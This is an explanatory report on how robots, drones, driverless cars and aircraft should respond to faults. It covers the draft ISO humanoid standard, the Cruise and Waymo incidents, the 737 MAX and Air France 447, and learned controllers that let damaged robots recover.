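It applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It does not cover humanoids in homes, shops or hospital wards, nor does it cover drones, road vehicles, exoskeletons or robots steered entirely by an operator. Part 1 covers the robot itself. Part 2 will cover its installation in a particular workplace, which involves many of the decisions about floors, loads and distances from people.

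In mid-2026 the standard was a committee draft, which ISO had opened for consultation. After the committee agrees on a draft, ISO's wider membership comments and votes on it before final approval. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a component supplier in the working group, dates the start of development to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline. On that schedule the standard would appear around July 2028, a year and a half after the European Union's new Machinery Regulation takes effect. In the meantime, makers who sell balancing robots in Europe will have to show that they meet the law without a standard written for their machines.

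Robot makers play a large part in drafting the standard. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Agility proposed it, and according to Tech Briefs (2025), the leaders of the American delegation include employees of Agility and Boston Dynamics. One of them, Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics, co-wrote the chapter on stability in Prather and Keller's study. These engineers know better than most people how such robots fail, but their employers benefit from a standard that their products can meet. Novanta says the group aims to define safe outcomes and leave the technical means to manufacturers, which gives makers room to improve their robots but leaves more for an assessor to judge.

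### How Digit stops

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that the company's third-generation Digit robot at first had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new risk because Digit fell over when communication between the two failed.

The next version of Digit carried its safety controller on board, in a dedicated industrial computer separate from the one that runs the robot, so that it could step in if the main software had a bug or made a bad decision. Agility Robotics announced this computer in March 2025, together with a category 1 stop. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that this stop keeps the power on until the robot can stop without falling over. Digit now also stops this way when it loses communication, the fault that used to make it fall.

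According to the announcement, the safety computer's functions meet performance level d. That rating doesn't measure how often Digit successfully carries out the computer's order while carrying a load in mid-stride, and the announcement gives no figure for this. Agility did not consider the new stop sufficient to protect people around the robot, and it kept its deployed Digits behind barriers. Tech Briefs reports that Melonee Wise, the company's chief product officer, said at a 2025 trade show that there were "zero 'cooperatively safe' humanoid robots". By "cooperatively safe", Wise meant able to share a space with people without handling the same object at the same time.

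The barriers take up a lot of space. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, told Bloomberg, in the report Claims Journal carried, that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs a 10-by-20 enclosure. If those dimensions are in feet, the enclosures would cover about 2,800 square metres.

In September 2026 Agility unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work without them. Tangermann quotes the company as saying that the robot responds to people by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". Pras Velagapudi, the company's chief technology officer, said the response depends on what sort of human presence the robot detects. The robot responds this way to people, while it is still working properly, but sitting down also helps with faults because a robot that is already seated when its power fails has little or no distance left to fall.

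Digit 5 needs such precautions more than the 65 kg robot in the example. It weighs 129 kg and is 1.81 metres tall, according to 凤凰网's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites the company. If its centre of mass is at the same proportion of its height, a fall from standing would release nearly 1,200 joules, about twice as much as the lighter robot's fall. A full load of 22.7 kg would add to that. Agility plans to open early access in the first half of 2027 and begin commercial sales towards the end of that year, so it is not yet known how well Digit 5's precautions work in ordinary use.

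### Losing a rotor in flight

Cutting power to a drone in the air always makes it fall. If a 1.5 kg drone switches off its motors 30 metres up, it hits the ground at about 24 metres per second, ignoring air resistance, with 440 joules of energy. That is three quarters of the falling humanoid's energy, although the drone has a fortieth of the humanoid's mass.

A quadrotor is a drone with four rotors and no spare. Two rotors spin clockwise and two anticlockwise, with rotors that spin the same way placed opposite each other. Each rotor twists the body in the direction opposite to its own spin, and in normal flight the four twists cancel out. When one rotor fails, its corner loses lift and the drone starts to flip. The flight controller can keep it from flipping over by slowing or stopping the opposite rotor, which balances the two sides again. But the two rotors that now carry most of the weight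 spin in the same direction, so their twists don't cancel and the whole drone begins to spin.

*Stability and Control of a Quadrocopter Despite the Complete Loss of One, Two, or Three Propellers* (Mueller and D'Andrea, 2014) describes a controller that lets a drone spin after it loses propellers. The controller gives up the drone's heading, the direction its nose points, and controls only the axis about which the drone turns. The drone hovers while that axis is vertical. The controller can also tilt the axis slightly by varying the rotors' thrust during each turn, which moves the drone sideways. The drone can then fly to a clear spot and land there. Mueller and D'Andrea confirmed in flight experiments that the method works.

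This is a clear example of a degraded mode, because the drone gives up only what it doesn't need for landing. The designer must also provide spare thrust in advance, since two rotors carrying all the weight must each produce twice their normal hovering thrust. A drone whose payload already uses most of its motors' power would sink or crash, however good its controller was.

Spinning after a rotor failure makes a drone's sensors less useful. Earlier controllers for this fault relied on satellite positioning or on cameras around a laboratory to locate the drone. In *Autonomous Quadrotor Flight Despite Rotor Failure With Onboard Vision Sensors* (2021), Sihao Sun, Giovanni Cioffi and colleagues flew a damaged quadrotor using only its onboard sensors. It spun at more than 20 radians per second, or over three turns a second, which blurs ordinary camera images. In dim light they had better results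 with an event camera, which registers changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking whole pictures. Because a drone flying this way depends on its cameras, one that lost them along with a rotor would have far fewer options.

### When the controlled stop fails

The drone's difficulty leads to the main objection to powered stops, which is that they depend on parts the fault may have disabled. This is true of an arm's category 1 stop and of a controlled kneel, which needs the knee motors, joint sensors, balancing policy and battery. Prather and Keller point out that a balancing robot can fail even while carrying out a safety function. A designer who replaces the power cut with a controlled descent must therefore still decide what happens if the descent goes wrong.

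A power cut remains useful at that point, even though it makes the robot fall. The robot's height, weight and current speed limit the energy of the fall, and the robot lands within roughly its own length of where it stood. A robot with live motors and faulty joint sensors can keep drawing energy from its battery, and may thrash or stagger out of the area people are avoiding. If somebody's hand is caught in the robot's folding knee, the motors also need to stop pushing, whatever the balancing policy commands.

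The hard part is choosing when to cut power. If the safety controller does so at the first sign of trouble, it turns recoverable stumbles into falls, but if it waits until the robot is clearly failing, it may be too late to act, since the whole fall in the earlier example lasts 1.25 seconds. One workable design sets postures that the robot must reach by specific times as it kneels, and abandons the attempt if the robot misses one. The check has to use a sensor other than the one that may have failed.

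Some protection works without the robot making a decision. An electric motor with its windings connected together resists being turned, so a robot wired to do this when power fails would sink more slowly, without needing any software. This can't help at a knee whose gears have broken. Prather and Keller also mention soft contact points, a low centre of gravity, air bags and, in hazardous areas, overhead gantries that could catch the robot. A parachute with its own trigger and power supply can slow a falling drone if there is enough height for it to open.

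Reserve power, as in level 3-1, lets a robot kneel after its main battery dies. If kneeling takes three seconds at an average of one kilowatt, it uses 3,000 joules, or less than one watt-hour. A small battery can store that much, so the engineering problem is delivering it fast enough through wiring that the original fault has not damaged.

The distance between the robot and people has to allow for the last of these measures as well as the first. A maker may show that its robot nearly always kneels when undamaged, but safety after a fault depends on how often it kneels with a part already broken. Without that figure, the people who lay out a workplace have to leave room for the robot to fall.

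## What happened when cars and aircraft stopped, or carried on with bad information?

Road and air accidents are useful evidence about when a machine should stop, because investigators have used recorded data to reconstruct several of them almost second by second. A car stays upright without power, so the danger of stopping one depends mainly on where it stops.

### Where a driverless car should stop

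When a driverless car cannot continue its trip, it should reach a *minimal risk condition*. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. At J3016's level 3 of driving automation, a person must be ready to take over and bring the car to that condition. At level 4, which robotaxi companies aim for, the car must reach it by itself.

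J3016 allows the car to stop in its current path, leave the traffic lanes first, or drive back to its depot, depending on the fault and the conditions. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* sets requirements for the two simplest options, a straight stop and a stop within the lane. A straight stop needs little more than brakes, while staying in the lane also takes steering and some way of finding the lane markings. To pull over, the car must also detect whether the space beside it is clear. The car therefore has to work out which manoeuvres it can still perform, then compare the risk of making each one with the risk of standing where it would leave the car.

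The risk of standing in a lane rises steeply with the speed of the traffic. A driver who comes up behind the stopped car needs this much room:

distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking rate)

A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes firmly, at 6 metres per second squared, needs 120 metres to stop from 30 metres per second (108 km/h), but only about 17 metres from 8 metres per second, a typical city speed. The examples in *Minimal risk condition*, a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, are consistent with this difference. A car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might pull onto the hard shoulder, whereas a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) might stop at once.

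Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who has worked on J3016, argues that its definition is too weak. In an essay for Stanford CIS (2022), Smith imagines a car that hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to find a clear path to the shoulder. Stopping in the lane may be its best option, but Smith would count the stop as a failure because a working system could have reached the shoulder. If the best available stop always counts as success, any car that can brake qualifies as level 4. Smith would require a stop outside the traffic lanes unless the road, or a part of the car other than its driving system, makes that impossible.

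Regulators have not fully settled what counts as an unsafe place for a driverless car to stop. The United Nations body for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulation for driverless cars on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Two months earlier, SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on the proposed text, pointed out that it did not define an unsafe stopping place or require manufacturers to report a stop in one.

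### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and General Motors. This is a reason to be cautious about the legal review, but less so about Exponent's reconstruction of the car's movements.

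Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Exponent found the Cruise car's software had correctly detected and tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle until the first impact. The car slowed slightly a fraction of a second before it hit her at 18.6 miles per hour (30 km/h). She fell, and most of her body dropped out of the lidar's view. According to Carrier Management (2024), the left wheel ran over her before the car stopped.

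The car would have blocked a lane if it had stayed there. Its software had classified the frontal impact as a side collision and was programmed to pull over after one, so the car set off again with the pedestrian underneath. Smart Cities Dive reports that it reached 7.7 miles per hour (12 km/h) and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She suffered serious injuries.

According to Electrek (2024), a side camera still showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact to the final stop, and the software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them as a person. A pedestrian who vanishes from view at the moment of a collision is quite likely to be under the car, so losing track of her should have made the software less likely to drive on. The investigators concluded, in a report quoted by IoT World Today, that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would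 not have continued without investigating.

A remote worker could hardly have prevented the dragging. The car covered 20 feet at a top speed of 7.7 miles per hour, which took about three and a half seconds if it sped up and slowed down evenly. In that time, someone would have had to open the video, understand it and send a command. Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation could not establish exactly what Cruise's remote staff saw that evening.

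California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise says one of the state's reasons was that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their collision software so that they would remain stationary after a similar crash. Many of the company's leaders lost their jobs and it cut its workforce by 24%, according to the self-driving safety specialist Philip Koopman (2024). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

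A rule that a car must always stay where it is after a crash would also go wrong sometimes, for instance on a railway crossing. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal for the new UN regulation. It would clarify that a driverless car may move after a collision before anyone has verified the state of its driving system, if it needs to move. In the Cruise crash, though, the space under the car needed checking, and a check of the driving system for broken parts might have found nothing wrong.

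### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's robotaxis stopped in junctions and traffic lanes, although nothing on board had broken.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They passed more than 7,000 dark lights that Saturday. Sometimes a car sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed, then waited for an answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars. The Voice of San Francisco reports that a company director told city supervisors the checks caused few problems early in the blackout. By evening, far more cars were sending requests, and the remote workers could not keep up.

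More than 1,500 cars were stuck for two minutes or longer, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). When the city held a hearing the following March, Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. If 1,500 cars requested help at once, all 70 operators were on duty and each answer took two minutes, the last car would wait 43 minutes. The actual requests came over several hours, but some operators were probably off duty.

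Stationary cars also made the queue of requests for operators worse. Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so operators might have had to free particular cars first. If operators answered requests in the order they arrived, they could have ended up helping a car that was still blocked.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three stopped cars got in the way of emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire. An emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline. Workers had to retrieve more than 60 cars by hand.

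Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The staffing was inadequate, but the cars' design also contributed. The cars were designed to wait where they were when unsure, even in a junction, and had no good fallback if no answer came. According to Smith, a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3.

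The failures in the power cut also had a shared cause, which is the problem that limits two-channel safety circuits. Normally, cars need help for mostly unrelated reasons, but in a blackout hundreds of them meet the same problem together. A precaution that works for one car can therefore fail when the whole fleet needs it at once.

Waymo paused its service and told its cars to pull over and park. It later gave the cars more information about regional power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively. The company also told the city that it had trained its hotline staff further and created a system for handling the most urgent problems first. However, cars that request confirmation less often before crossing may make more mistakes, and the published figures do not show how many mistakes the remote workers had been catching.

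California has since tightened its rules. Under regulations announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, companies must answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds. Local officials can also declare an area off limits, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars out of it, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*.

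Waymo's cars blocked San Francisco's streets again on 4 July 2026. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that cars idling in holiday traffic ran out of charge and stayed in the road for hours. A car that waits with its computers and sensors on drains the battery it needs to move, so a long wait can leave it stranded. Waymo suspended its service when storms flooded parts of the Bay Area that November, as CBS News reports in *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). Suspending service early can let cars park while they still have a choice of places.

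Continuing to drive has also caused trouble. The day before the flood suspension, KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported that a state order had taken Waymo's cars off freeways. The company linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

An aircraft in flight cannot stop the way a car can stop in its lane. If part of its automation goes wrong, the crew can switch that part off, but they still have to fly and land the aircraft.

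Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, about 12 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. In its 2019 final report, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee traced the events to a sensor that measured *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing loses much of its lift (a stall). The aircraft had two such sensors, and the left one had been reading about 21 degrees too high since mechanics installed it as a replacement.

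MCAS, a program Boeing had added to adjust how the aircraft handled, used only one of the sensors at a time, and on this flight it used the faulty one. The false reading indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall, so MCAS tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. The pilots could reverse the movement with a switch on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the switch. It could repeat this any number of times, moving the tail by up to 2.5 degrees each time. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, who corrected it less fully. The aircraft then dived into the sea.

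The same aircraft had flown with the same faulty sensor the evening before. That crew stopped the faulty automation by cutting the electric power to the tail adjustment, then used a hand wheel instead and continued safely to Jakarta. But their written report left out important details, including that they had cut the power, and the aircraft took off again the next morning with the sensor still faulty.

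On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. Its left sensor had suddenly begun to report an angle of about 75 degrees, and MCAS again pushed the nose down. The crew cut the electric power, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but could not move the hand wheel, the backup that had worked for the Lion Air crew. This was probably because the aircraft was flying so fast that air pressure held the tail in place. The crew restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

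Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX. The US Federal Aviation Administration cleared it to fly again in November 2020 with a revised MCAS, which compared both angle-of-attack sensors and did nothing if their readings differed by 5.5 degrees or more. It could act only once each time the angle of attack became too high, and the pilots could always overpower it with the control column.

When two sensors disagree, a system can't tell from those readings alone which one is right. MCAS can switch itself off in that case because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. A humanoid's balancing policy can't switch itself off when two knee sensors disagree. The robot needs a third source of information, such as the motion of its trunk, or a way of kneeling that works whichever reading is right.

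### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 shows what can happen when automation correctly detects bad data and hands control to people. On 1 June 2009 the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measured its airspeed. The readings became inconsistent, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode that no longer prevented a stall.

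The final report of France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, describes the next four and a half minutes. The crew could have kept the aircraft close to level by holding a known nose angle and engine power until the readings returned. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. Valid airspeed readings returned within about a minute of the first fault, but the crew never recognised the stall, and the aircraft fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

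The stall warning probably added to the confusion. At measured speeds below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silenced the warning. The aircraft was so deeply stalled that its measured speed fell below this limit, so rejecting doubtful data made the most dangerous part of the flight seem less dangerous. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measured speed rose and the warning came back.

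European regulators required airlines to replace the type of probe that had iced up, and the BEA recommended more training in flying by hand at high altitude. Neither measure changed the basic difficulty that the automation hands control to people when their instruments are least trustworthy. Having a person available was not enough in San Francisco, where remote workers had too many cars to deal with, or here, even though the pilots were on board and had only one aircraft to handle.

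### Ingenuity's failed inclinometer

A year after the Mars helicopter Ingenuity survived its false timestamps, it lost a sensor on the ground. To save energy during the Martian winter, the helicopter was shutting down each night, which let it cool to about −80 °C. NASA's *Keeping Our Sense of Direction* reports that checks before the 29th flight showed the inclinometer had stopped working.

The inclinometer measured the direction of gravity before take-off, which told the navigation software how far the helicopter was tilted. An error at this point can grow quickly. On Earth, for example, a tilt estimate that is wrong by one degree makes gravity look like a sideways acceleration of:

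9.81 × sin(1°) ≈ 0.17 metres per second squared

Uncorrected, this would make the position estimate wrong by almost nine metres after ten seconds on Earth, or a little over three metres in Mars's weaker gravity. Ingenuity's camera could correct some of the drift in flight, but the software still needed a reasonable starting value.

The helicopter's inertial sensor could also estimate its tilt at rest. The estimate was less accurate than the inclinometer's, but the engineers judged it good enough for a safe take-off. They had written a software patch for this situation before Ingenuity reached Mars. The patch intercepted the inclinometer's useless messages and replaced them with messages based on the inertial sensor, so the navigation software could run unchanged.

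The team sent the patch to Mars and planned further checks before flying. Space Explored (2022) reports that Ingenuity then flew for over a minute and covered 179 metres. This is good evidence that a machine can operate safely with a known, permanent fault. However, the conditions were favourable because the helicopter was standing still, nobody was near it, and the engineers had days to decide. They also knew which sensor had failed and had a substitute ready.

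### What applies to learned robots

None of these events supports a general rule to stop or to continue. The Cruise car would not have dragged the pedestrian if it had stayed still, but cars that stayed still during the power cut held up an ambulance. Switching off MCAS saved one Lion Air flight, while the loss of the autopilot began the events that led to the crash of Air France 447.

The Cruise car pulled over, which makes sense after a minor side collision, and the 737 MAX lowered its nose, which makes sense near a stall. Both responded more or less as their designers intended, but neither situation existed. A better estimate of what was happening would have helped more than a better rule for choosing between stopping and continuing, unless the rule also allowed for the estimate being wrong. Both companies later allowed for such errors, Cruise by changing its cars to stay still after a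 collision and Boeing by limiting how much damage MCAS could do with a false reading.

This lesson applies to robots with learned controllers, which can also respond to a false joint reading in a way that would be sensible if the reading were true. Limits on repeated corrections would be useful here too. If a robot has made the same balancing correction five times without the expected effect, that is evidence that one of its readings is wrong.

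The repairs are harder to transfer to a trained policy. MCAS consisted of explicit instructions, so engineers could find the part that relied on a single sensor and add a comparison. A trained policy has no such line of code. Engineers can retrain it, but that may change its behaviour in other situations, so they would have to test it again. They can also correct its inputs, as NASA's patch did, or put conventional limits on its commands. But a substitute reading that is good enough for conventional navigation software may still differ from anything in the policy's training. Robotaxis fall between these cases because they combine trained networks that recognise objects with other software and explicit rules.

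The aircraft also had trained pilots on board, who had minutes to act. Pilots saved one Lion Air flight but not the next. A humanoid falls too quickly for anyone to take over. But a warehouse robot carries no passengers, so its designers, unlike an aircraft's, can sacrifice the machine to protect people.

We can't tell from these cases how often each response goes wrong, because investigators study disasters and rarely write long reports about a car that stopped needlessly and caused no harm. On the night that some Waymo cars blocked the streets, others passed thousands of dark traffic lights. To compare stopping with carrying on, researchers would need to know how often each ended safely after the same fault, which they can measure more directly with experiments on robots than with accident reports.

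## How do learned controllers keep a damaged robot moving?

Researchers have tested many damaged robots, but mostly to see how well they keep moving, and seldom to compare that with stopping. Some controllers use trial and error to find a new way of moving after the damage. Others are single policies trained on thousands of simulated breakdowns, so they can continue without a pause when a real one occurs. This difference matters for a robot that can fall in little more than a second.

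### Searching for a new gait

The first approach goes back to *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (2006), in which Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a four-legged robot that started without a model of how its parts fitted together. The robot made a movement, recorded how its body tilted, and generated several candidate models that would explain the result. It then picked a movement for which the models predicted different outcomes, and the result ruled some of them out. Once it had a good model, the robot used it to work out how to walk. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model and worked out a new gait.

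*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014; published in *Nature* in 2015) describes a six-legged robot that adapted to damage without first working out what had happened to its body. The robot measured only its walking speed. If the speed fell sharply, it tried other gaits until it found a good one, a method called *intelligent trial and error*.

Trying gaits at random would take far too long. Each gait has 36 settings with 21 possible values each, which gives about 10⁴⁷ combinations. Loria's *Press material for "Robots that can adapt like animals" (Nature cover)* compares this to the number of water molecules on Earth. The robot therefore needs a short list of promising gaits before it is damaged.

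#### A map of gaits

Cully and colleagues describe each gait by the fraction of time that each of the robot's six feet spends on the ground. They round each fraction to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, which gives 5⁶, or 15,625, types of gait. A program searches for the fastest gait of each type in a simulation of the undamaged robot and stores the best it has found in a map. It starts with 400 random gaits, then repeatedly copies a gait from the map, changes a few settings at random and simulates the result. It adds the new gait to the map if there is none of that type yet, or if the new gait is faster than the one it would replace.

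After 40 million repetitions, which took about two weeks on a 16-core computer, the map held around 13,000 gaits. The researchers had expected the feet to touch the ground in every gait, but the program found one in which the robot lies on its back and crawls on its elbows.

The program collects many different ways to walk because some of them may hardly use whichever part later breaks. It doesn't prepare for particular kinds of damage.

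#### Choosing what to try

After damage, the simulated speeds are no longer reliable, but they are still a useful starting point. The robot corrects them with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that gives both a prediction and a measure of uncertainty for every gait x:

predicted speed(x) = simulated speed(x) + kᵀK⁻¹ (measured speeds − simulated speeds)

uncertainty(x)² = k(x, x) − kᵀK⁻¹k

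The bracket contains the errors found so far, one for each gait the robot has tried. The vector k gives the similarity between gait x and each of those gaits, and the matrix K gives their similarity to one another, plus a small allowance for measurement noise. Similarity is 1 for identical gaits and shrinks with the distance d between them on the map:

similarity = (1 + √5d/ρ + 5d²/3ρ²) × exp(−√5d/ρ), with ρ = 0.4

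A bad result for one gait therefore lowers the predictions for similar gaits and barely affects very different ones. The robot next tries the gait with the highest value of:

predicted speed + κ × uncertainty, with κ = 0.05

The second term is a bonus for gaits the robot has little information about. The search ends when the best speed measured so far is at least 90% of the highest speed predicted for any gait on the map.

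Suppose the map holds only three gaits, and one leg has just lost power. Gait A has that leg's foot on the ground 75% of the time, gait B 50% and gait C never. All speeds are in metres per second.

| Gait | Simulated speed | Prediction after first trial | With uncertainty bonus | Prediction after second trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
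| C | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

Before the first trial, every gait has the same uncertainty, so the robot tries A, the fastest in simulation. It reaches a speed of only 0.05, which is 0.25 less than predicted. B is at a distance of 0.25 from A, which gives a similarity of 0.75 under the formula, so B's predicted speed drops by three quarters of the shortfall in A's speed, to about 0.10. C is at a distance of 0.75 from A, with a similarity of 0.17, so its predicted speed drops only to 0.21.

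The uncertainty is now close to zero for A, 0.66 for B and 0.99 for C. Multiplying these values by 0.05 gives the bonuses, and C has the highest total. The robot tries C and measures 0.22. No gait has a higher prediction, so this result is above the 90% threshold and the search ends after two trials, without the robot trying B.

The stopping rule depends only on whether a better gait is likely to exist. If C had reached only 0.15, the search would still have ended there, because the prediction for B would have fallen to about 0.09. The rule includes no check on whether a gait of 0.15 is steady enough to use near people.

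#### Results on real robots

Cully and colleagues tested the method on a real six-legged robot, with 40 runs for each condition. They compared it with a standard hand-designed gait that moves three legs at a time.

| Condition | Standard gait (m/s) | Median speed after search (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
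| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four damage conditions, the search took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials. The paper's summary gives a time of less than two minutes, which holds for most runs, but about one in twenty took longer than 134 seconds. In two of the 240 runs, the robot reached the limit of 20 trials without meeting the stopping rule and used the best gait it had found.

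A robot arm with eight joints had to drop a ball into a bin despite joints that were stuck or gave false angles. It had 15 runs with each of 14 kinds of damage and failed in nine of the 210 runs. All nine failures involved two kinds of damage, for which it succeeded in only 60% and 80% of runs because the map contained no movement that worked. Loria nevertheless reported in its press material that the arm "always" found a way to do its task.

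These results are strong, given that nobody had programmed the robots for this damage. But the six-legged robot measured its speed with an on-board depth camera. A robot that loses both its camera and its knee, like the one in the warehouse, could not evaluate its own trials this way.

It also can't tell why it has slowed down. After the university waxed the laboratory floor, a gait that had worked many times failed completely. The robot searched for a new gait and was walking again a few minutes later. But a robot might also slow down because it is pushing against a person, and a search for speed would then favor a gait that pushes past them. Similarly, the Cruise car drove on because its software had misread what it had hit.

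### The danger of trial and error

The robot can't predict the result of each trial well. In the search by Cully and colleagues, each trial is five seconds of walking, so a typical search includes 40 seconds of walking with gaits that may fail. The damaged robot sometimes flipped over. The software scored a flip as zero distance, the same as standing still, although a flip is more dangerous to anyone nearby. A small six-legged robot can tolerate these risks because it is low and can rest between trials. A 65 kg humanoid could release hundreds of joules in each failed trial, and with a powerless knee it would probably fall before finishing the first one.

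Trials can also cause further damage. In *Safety-Aware Robot Damage Recovery Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization and Simulated Priors*, Papaspyros, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues (2016) point out that searching only for speed pushes a robot towards its mechanical limits. Their example is the iCub, a child-sized humanoid that costs about €250,000. Testing gaits in simulation beforehand isn't enough, because a gait that is safe for an intact robot can harm a damaged one.

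Their solution is to predict safety as well as speed. A second Gaussian process estimates whether each gait will keep the forces at the robot's points of contact below a limit. The robot then picks the gait with the highest value of:

expected improvement in speed × probability of staying within the limit

Suppose one gait has an expected improvement of 0.10 metres per second but only a 20% chance of staying within the limit, while another has an expected improvement of 0.05 and a 90% chance. The first scores 0.02 and the second 0.045, so the robot tries the second.

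Papaspyros and colleagues tested this on a simulated iCub that had to crawl with locked or bent joints. The original method broke the force limit in about 29 of the 30 trials in each search. The constrained version broke it in fewer than 10 trials for three kinds of damage and in 14 for the fourth. It also found faster safe gaits than the original method.

This is a large improvement, but almost half of the trials with the fourth kind of damage were still unsafe. The robot also measures the forces only during a trial, so it can detect that a gait is too rough only by performing it. Other methods avoid this by starting from gaits already known to be safe and cautiously testing similar ones, but after unknown damage the robot may not have any safe gaits to start from. Because the limit protects only the robot, a designer who wanted to protect people would also need to limit something like how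 far the robot lurches sideways, and keep everyone outside that distance until the search ended.

#### Searching without a reset

Outside a laboratory, there may be no one to set a robot back on its feet after a bad trial, so each trial begins in whatever position the last one left it. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (Kim, 2026) studied this problem with a simulated six-legged robot that lost a leg, lost the lower part of a leg, or had a leg lock. The robot had up to ten trials, each starting with a 0.75-second test.

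Cully and colleagues add a bonus for uncertainty, but Kim subtracts a penalty for it, so the robot favors gaits it can predict well. The robot also looks for gaits that should last, since one that works for a second may deteriorate later. Compared with a version of the older method, Kim's method raised the quality of the final gait by 0.106 on a scale from 0 to 1 and cut the share of very poor final gaits by 28 percentage points. In a smaller test, removing the penalty made the results worse, which suggests that the penalty itself helped.

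Kim also compared searching for a new gait with keeping the old one. When a leg locked, searching produced a better final gait but slightly lower average quality over the whole recovery, though that difference was small enough to be due to chance. The old gait still worked fairly well with a locked leg, so the quality lost during the trials roughly cancelled out the later improvement. After the loss of a leg, the old gait scored less than 0.1, so the robot had little to lose by searching. A search therefore makes the most sense when the robot can barely move, which is also when its trials are least predictable.

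### Training a policy to carry on

A robot that is already falling has no time to experiment, so the second approach runs the experiments in simulation, where falls are harmless, before the robot starts work. The main technique is randomised *fault injection*, which means breaking the simulated robot in random ways during training. Developers use a similar technique to prepare policies for missing camera images.

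Gravina and colleagues trained a policy on 8,192 simulated robots at once, and their 68 kg four-legged robot kept walking with a powerless knee. In each run of up to 20 seconds, the training program picks a joint and a moment at random. From that moment on, it multiplies the joint's torque by a factor that starts at 0.25, which leaves the motor a quarter of its strength. Starting with dead motors would make the task too hard to learn from. Each time a robot copes well with the fault, the factor for that joint drops by 0.0125, so the motor is completely dead after 20 successes.

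#### A critic that sees the fault

On a real robot, the policy receives no signal that a motor has died. The simulator has this information, and Gravina and colleagues use it in training without giving it to the policy. They train two networks. The *actor* is the policy that will later run on the robot. The *critic* estimates how much reward the robot will still earn, and training uses this estimate to judge the actor's choices. Since the robot doesn't need the critic after training, the critic can use information that the robot's sensors can't measure, including a list of which joints have failed.

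The critic compresses its information into 32 numbers, r. The actor produces its own 32 numbers, r̂, from recent readings of its body, and training penalises the difference:

total loss = usual training loss + λ × average of (r̂ − r)²

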